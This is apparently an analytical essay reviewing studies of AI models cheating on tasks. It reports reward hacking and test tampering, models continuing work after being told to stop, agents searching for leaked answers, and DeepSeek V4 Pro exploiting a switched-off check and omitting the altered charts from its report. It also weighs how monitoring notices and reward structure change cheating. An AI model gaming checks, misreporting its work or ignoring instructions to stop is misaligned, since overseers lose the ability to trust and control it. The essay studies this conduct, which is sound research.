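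In *why do models task game*, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash also often kept trying to make the program faster after a notice told them that nobody would keep their work and that they didn't need to do any more. Gemini did so even after it was told to end the session. This could be a habit, or the models could have acquired an objective in training that their instructions couldn't easily replace.

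Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only to block one way of cheating. This worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by changing tests. By contrast, GPT-5 and o3 had used four methods, each in more than 14% of their cheating, and three of those don't require changing the tests. In a more extreme example, the research group Palisade told models to beat a chess engine far too strong for them. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that o3 never won a normal game but tampered with the game in 88% of its runs.

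In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) blocked every source from which coding agents might get the answer. Nearly every model still tried to find it, moving on to increasingly specialized methods, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui calls this a shortcut learned from training environments that leaked answers, not a sign of intelligence. That may well explain where the methods came from. But an agent that chooses a new method because the last one failed is searching through its methods, even if it learned all of them in training. Only an agent that went through a fixed list regardless of the results would fit the pattern view.

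Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Cheating rose by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. The pattern view predicts a smaller increase outside coding, since much of the training was on coding and mathematics. But some of the tendency carried over to unfamiliar work. The researchers couldn't determine whether the models had generalized from tricks that training rewarded or from the style of reasoning it taught.

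A model's cheating rate doesn't measure how much it optimizes. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated in a UK AI Security Institute test of cybersecurity tasks. InternetUA notes that in December 2026 the security company Gray Swan reported rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra may search just as much as the other models, but for solutions that its users would accept.

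### A check that was switched off

One documented case comes close to testing whether a predicted consequence changes a model's choice. In *why do models task game*, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The automatic check for speed and appearance was temporarily off. The model was supposed to submit its work if it succeeded and undo its changes if it didn't.

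In one run, the model noticed early that nothing would catch a change in the charts, and several times decided not to exploit this. It twice undid changes that had altered the charts. Later, it compared an honest version that took 224 milliseconds with one that took 143 but matched only 7.7% of the original output. It chose the faster version and didn't mention the altered charts when it described its work. Only 2 of 77 runs ended this way.

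The researchers then restarted the run many times from just before the decision. The cheating disappeared when they added a notice that the check was working again, but a similar notice that the check was still off had little effect. The first notice therefore did more than remind the model of the requirement. The expected result of an action determined whether the model took it, whereas a model following a fixed habit of submitting work would not have changed its behavior. The researchers claim only that this can happen, not that it explains most cheating.

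In another run, the timings were unreliable and the model persuaded itself that its program was probably fast enough. Telling it that the check was back on did not make it more cautious. It submitted the work in 55 of 57 restarts, compared with 73 of 96 without the notice. In its traces, the model often wrote that it could try again if the check failed. That could be either an excuse or a correct judgement that failing the check would have little consequence.

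The researchers also varied the reward in the prime-number task. Suppose an agent that cared only about its reward expected to be caught cheating with probability c and then to receive nothing. Cheating would be worth 1 − c on average, so it would cheat whenever

c < 1 − r

where r is the reward for an honest program. If the reward is the share of tests passed, r is 5/6, and cheating pays only if c is below 1/6. If all six tests must pass, r is 0, and cheating pays unless the agent is certain to be caught. DeepSeek V4 Pro did cheat more under the all-or-nothing reward. But the exact amount of partial credit made no difference, although the formula implies that it should. The model seems to have distinguished between getting something and getting nothing, which is a much coarser comparison than an expected reward.
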